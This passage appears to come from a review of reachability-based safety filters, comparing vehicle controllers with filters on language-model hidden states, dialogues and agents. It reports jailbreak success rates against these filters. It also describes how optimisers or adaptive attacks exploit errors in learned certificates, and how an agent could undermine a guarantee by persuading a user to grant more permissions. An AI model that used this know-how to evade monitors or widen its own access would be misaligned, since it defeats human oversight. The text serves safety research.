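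The weak point of verified software is its specification. A verified payroll program can pay everyone correctly and still send the list of salaries to a stranger, unless the specification forbids it. Even so, software meets the five requirements well, which makes ARIA's move to cybersecurity understandable.

### Why harm resists definition

No test for conversations works like the test of the gap. Suppose someone asks an assistant how many tablets of a painkiller are dangerous. They may be a parent whose child has just swallowed some, or a person thinking of self-harm. A direct answer may save the child but endanger the person thinking of self-harm. A filter that sees only the text must treat both people alike, because their questions are identical. The vehicle had the same problem when its encoder omitted the lorry.

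Mootz and colleagues prove that in their example no monitor can detect the failure if it sees only the encoder's output and the controls, because a safe run and an unsafe run produce the same data. Unlike such a monitor, an assistant can ask the person a question, but the answer is more text, and the person may lie.

Knowing more about the person would help, but it wouldn't settle what counts as harm. Suppose two investors follow the same advice and each loses £1,000. Without it, one would have kept the money and the other would have lost £5,000. The advice harmed only the first, even though both may now have the same balance. Harm can also depend on how many people receive the advice. A tip to sell a share does little if one person follows it, but if a million do, the price may collapse. People also disagree about harm even when they know all the facts, as when a couple argues for years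 about whether the advice that ended their marriage was good.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, propose defining failure by outcomes instead of words. For a shopping assistant, failure could mean that the user's bank balance falls below their monthly cost of living. This works when one number captures the harm, but it protects against no other harm, so an assistant that buys the wrong medicine within budget counts as safe.

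### When refusing is not safe

Most safeguards for language models refuse when they detect danger, which can be as dangerous as switching off the controller of a moving car. In a driving simulation by Pandya and colleagues, one safeguard ended the run whenever it detected danger, although a real car would have kept moving. This safeguard had the lowest failure rate of all the safeguards, but the car reached its goal no more often than with no safeguard.

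Slower systems have the same problem. If an agent is moving a company's payroll to a new bank and stops after closing the old account, the staff don't get paid. A permission layer causes this failure if it enforces the bank's rules by refusing the agent's next request.

For the question about painkillers, the assistant can fall back on giving the number of a poison centre, which would help both people. But somebody has to find such a fallback for each kind of question, while full braking is right for the vehicle in every state.

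### Reachability inside language models

Researchers have built filters for language models anyway, by replacing harm with a label that a program can compute. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, and Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, built filters that act on hidden states, the internal vectors that a language model computes for each token (a word or part of one). Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, filter whole dialogues, and Pandya and colleagues filter the actions of agents.

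| Filter | State | Dynamics | Failure label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnik and Bansal | Hidden state of the latest token | The language model, always choosing the likeliest next token | A classifier of offensive language |
| Tran and colleagues | Hidden state of the latest token | One step, which the filter sets directly | A safe or unsafe label for the whole response |
| Hu and colleagues | 768 numbers, updated at each turn | A neural network trained on dialogues | A score from 1 to 5 that GPT-4o gives each reply |
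| Pandya and colleagues | An encoded text description of the scene | A simulator | Distance to an obstacle, or money left in the budget |

#### Filters on hidden states

Karnik and Bansal train a network to estimate V, the lowest margin over the rest of the reply. When V falls to a threshold, their filter tries small random changes to the hidden state and keeps the one with the highest V.

The vehicle's V shows whether the best control can still prevent a failure, while this V shows what will happen if nobody intervenes. A low value therefore triggers the filter but doesn't show that any intervention would prevent the failure. The state is also incomplete, because the next hidden state depends on stored information from every earlier token, which is left out to keep the state a fixed size.

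They tested five open models on prompts that had led to offensive replies. With the more cautious version of the filter, between 54% and 85% of the new replies were inoffensive, depending on the model. On Llama 2, the monitor caught 98% of the offensive replies but also flagged 25% of the harmless ones. On one test set, 14% of Llama 2's replies were offensive, and at that rate about three in five flags would be false alarms.

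Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that the label covers only offensive language. The filter would therefore pass a polite reply that recommended a fatal dose. In one of their examples, the filter replaced a disturbing passage with a question about how it would feel to be in the shoes of a snowstorm.

Tran and colleagues use the smooth rule instead, which limits how fast a safety function may fall. Their safety functions are neural networks trained on hidden states from safe and unsafe responses. At each token, the filter makes the smallest change to the hidden state's movement that satisfies the rule. Across nine kinds of attack on four models, this cut the average success rate from 6–51% to at most 1.3%. Each correction took 2.4 ms.

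They also prove that the corrected step satisfies the rule, so a hidden state in the learned safe set stays there under the local dynamics. But those dynamics assume that the filter sets the movement of the hidden state directly and that nothing disturbs it. The theorem doesn't cover how the language model then turns the hidden state into a token and computes the next hidden state. Tran and colleagues say that the guarantee depends on the learned functions capturing the intended property, and that it isn't a worst-case guarantee for the generated text.

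#### Filters on dialogues

Some attacks spread a harmful request over several harmless-looking messages. Hu and colleagues treat the conversation as a system that the user steers. One network updates the state after each message, and another predicts whether the next reply will be unsafe. Their barrier function is the worst prediction over all the messages the user might plausibly send next, so the user acts as the disturbance. The filter blocks a message if the prediction for it is too high.

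Their theorem guarantees that the conversation stays safe if, at every turn, no plausible next message leads to an unsafe prediction, either immediately or one turn later. The guarantee holds for the learned dynamics and the chosen set of plausible messages. Hu and colleagues say that this set is hard to determine in general, so in training they assume that the worst messages come from three known attack methods. This assumption leaves out any worse messages that other attacks might produce.

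Under that assumption, the filter works fairly well. It cut the success rate of one attack on GPT-4o from 60% to 3.5%, and the rates of the other two from 57% to 26% and from 73% to 33%. But a strict setting can also block harmless questions unlike those the filter has seen, which lowered Llama 3's score on a general-knowledge test from 66% to 47%.

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested the filter against seven attack methods as part of a comparison with their own defence. The filter cut the success rates of two methods from 45% and 87% without a defence to 7.5%. Two others still succeeded 86% and 87% of the time, down from 91% and 98%. On average, the filter reduced the attacks' success rate from 75% to 51%. This uneven protection is what one would expect if the bound on the user's messages is wrong.

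#### Filters for agents

Pandya and colleagues' method is closest to the original filter because its failure set is a physical or financial outcome. Their agent reads a text description of a road with obstacles and chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. They use reinforcement learning in a simulator to train one network that both estimates V and supplies the fallback action. When this network drove, it reached the goal safely in 77% of runs and failed in 19%. A version given the true position succeeded in 85% and failed in 13%.

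The monitor recognised 99% of the safe actions but only 56% of the unsafe ones, because it overestimated how well the fallback could recover. This is equivalent to V being too high in the vehicle example.

They also had the filter give verbal advice to a simulated driver, played by another language model. The researchers supplied the correct steering action, so the filter only had to be persuasive. The advice cut failures from 55% to 25% with an ordinary driver, and from 68% to 57% with a driver who listened only to urgent-sounding advice. Unlike full braking, which acts directly on the wheels, advice can be ignored, so it is a weak fallback even when the adviser knows the right answer.

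None of these results is a guarantee, because the trained networks only approximate the ideal filter. The method also needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably. Simulators exist for roads and shopping carts, but Pandya and colleagues say that many other tasks for agents lack one.

### Optimisers and the errors in a certificate

If V is correct, the filter's theorem holds for any nominal controller, however capable, but the controller's ability matters if V is wrong in some states.

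The filter in the earlier example brakes 15 cm too late at speeds between 2.9 and 3 m/s. A controller could be trained with a reward for its speed as it passes a sensor 1.4 m from the wall. A correct filter would hold it to 2.90 m/s there, but this one lets it pass at almost 3 m/s. Training therefore favours the speeds at which V is wrong, although the controller has no information about the filter's errors and no aim of hitting the wall.

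The training runs may look safe, because the vehicle stops about 22 cm short of the wall when there is no disturbance and crashes only when pushed hard. An engineer who logs V could notice the error, because the computed value drops by 15 cm as the braking vehicle slows through 2.9 m/s.

Training behind a filter is attractive because a correct filter need not reduce performance more than safety requires, as *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves for reinforcement learning. But if the training objective ignores safety, the controller doesn't learn to avoid an unsafe region that a faulty filter fails to block.

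*FAITH* (2026) trains controllers this way behind a learned filter and notes that its safety lemma "is not a guarantee for the deployed controller". *FAITH* keeps training the filter as the controller changes, and retains earlier unsafe and near-unsafe experience in the training data so that the filter doesn't forget it.

A learned disturbance can have the same weakness. When a safety controller and a disturbance are trained against each other, the disturbance becomes good at defeating that controller. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) points out that this disturbance may not be the worst case for the filtered controller, which behaves differently. The paper's remedy is to freeze the value network and train the disturbance further against many kinds of controller.

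No published experiment yet seems to show a learned controller finding and using the errors of a reachability filter. The nearest evidence comes from attacks on language models, where the attacker does the optimising. Tran and colleagues tested their filter against an attack that adapts to the defended model. On Gemma 2, the nine ordinary attacks never succeeded, but the adaptive attack succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 70% without the filter. Results varied widely between training runs. On the other three models, the adaptive attack succeeded between 2% and 25% of the time.

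This supports the argument but doesn't prove it. The researchers had left the adaptive attack out of the training data, so its success may be partly due to unfamiliarity rather than optimisation. On the smallest model, making the steering thirty times stronger cut the adaptive attack's success from 25% to about 1%, but raised the share of harmless requests the model refused from 29% to 70%.

A capable controller can also undermine the guarantee without finding any error in V. For example, it could drag the brakes for an hour, heating and weakening them. The filter would permit every command but then brake too late. The theorem covers any disturbance within the bound, but it assumes that the controller can't change the bound or the brakes. A language-model agent has more ways to change the conditions a guarantee assumes, such as persuading a user to grant it another permission.

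*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that trains mainly in one corridor and then finds a high-reward shortcut. Its learned world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but has no data on the forklifts there. Delgrange proposes that the verifier mark such routes as uncertified until the robot has collected enough data. Like the cautious vehicle that treats unseen space as solid, an agent restricted in this way could do very little in an unfamiliar setting.

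A proof that covers every state would leave no error in V for an optimiser to find. The exact checks by Clement and colleagues covered networks with layers of 32 units, while Karnik and Bansal's value network has 16,384 in each layer. AI provers may make exact checks possible at that size. Even then, the proof would show only that the language model never produces text that the classifier labels offensive, and an optimiser could look for harmful text that the classifier accepts. The vehicle doesn't have this weakness, because a gap below zero is a crash.
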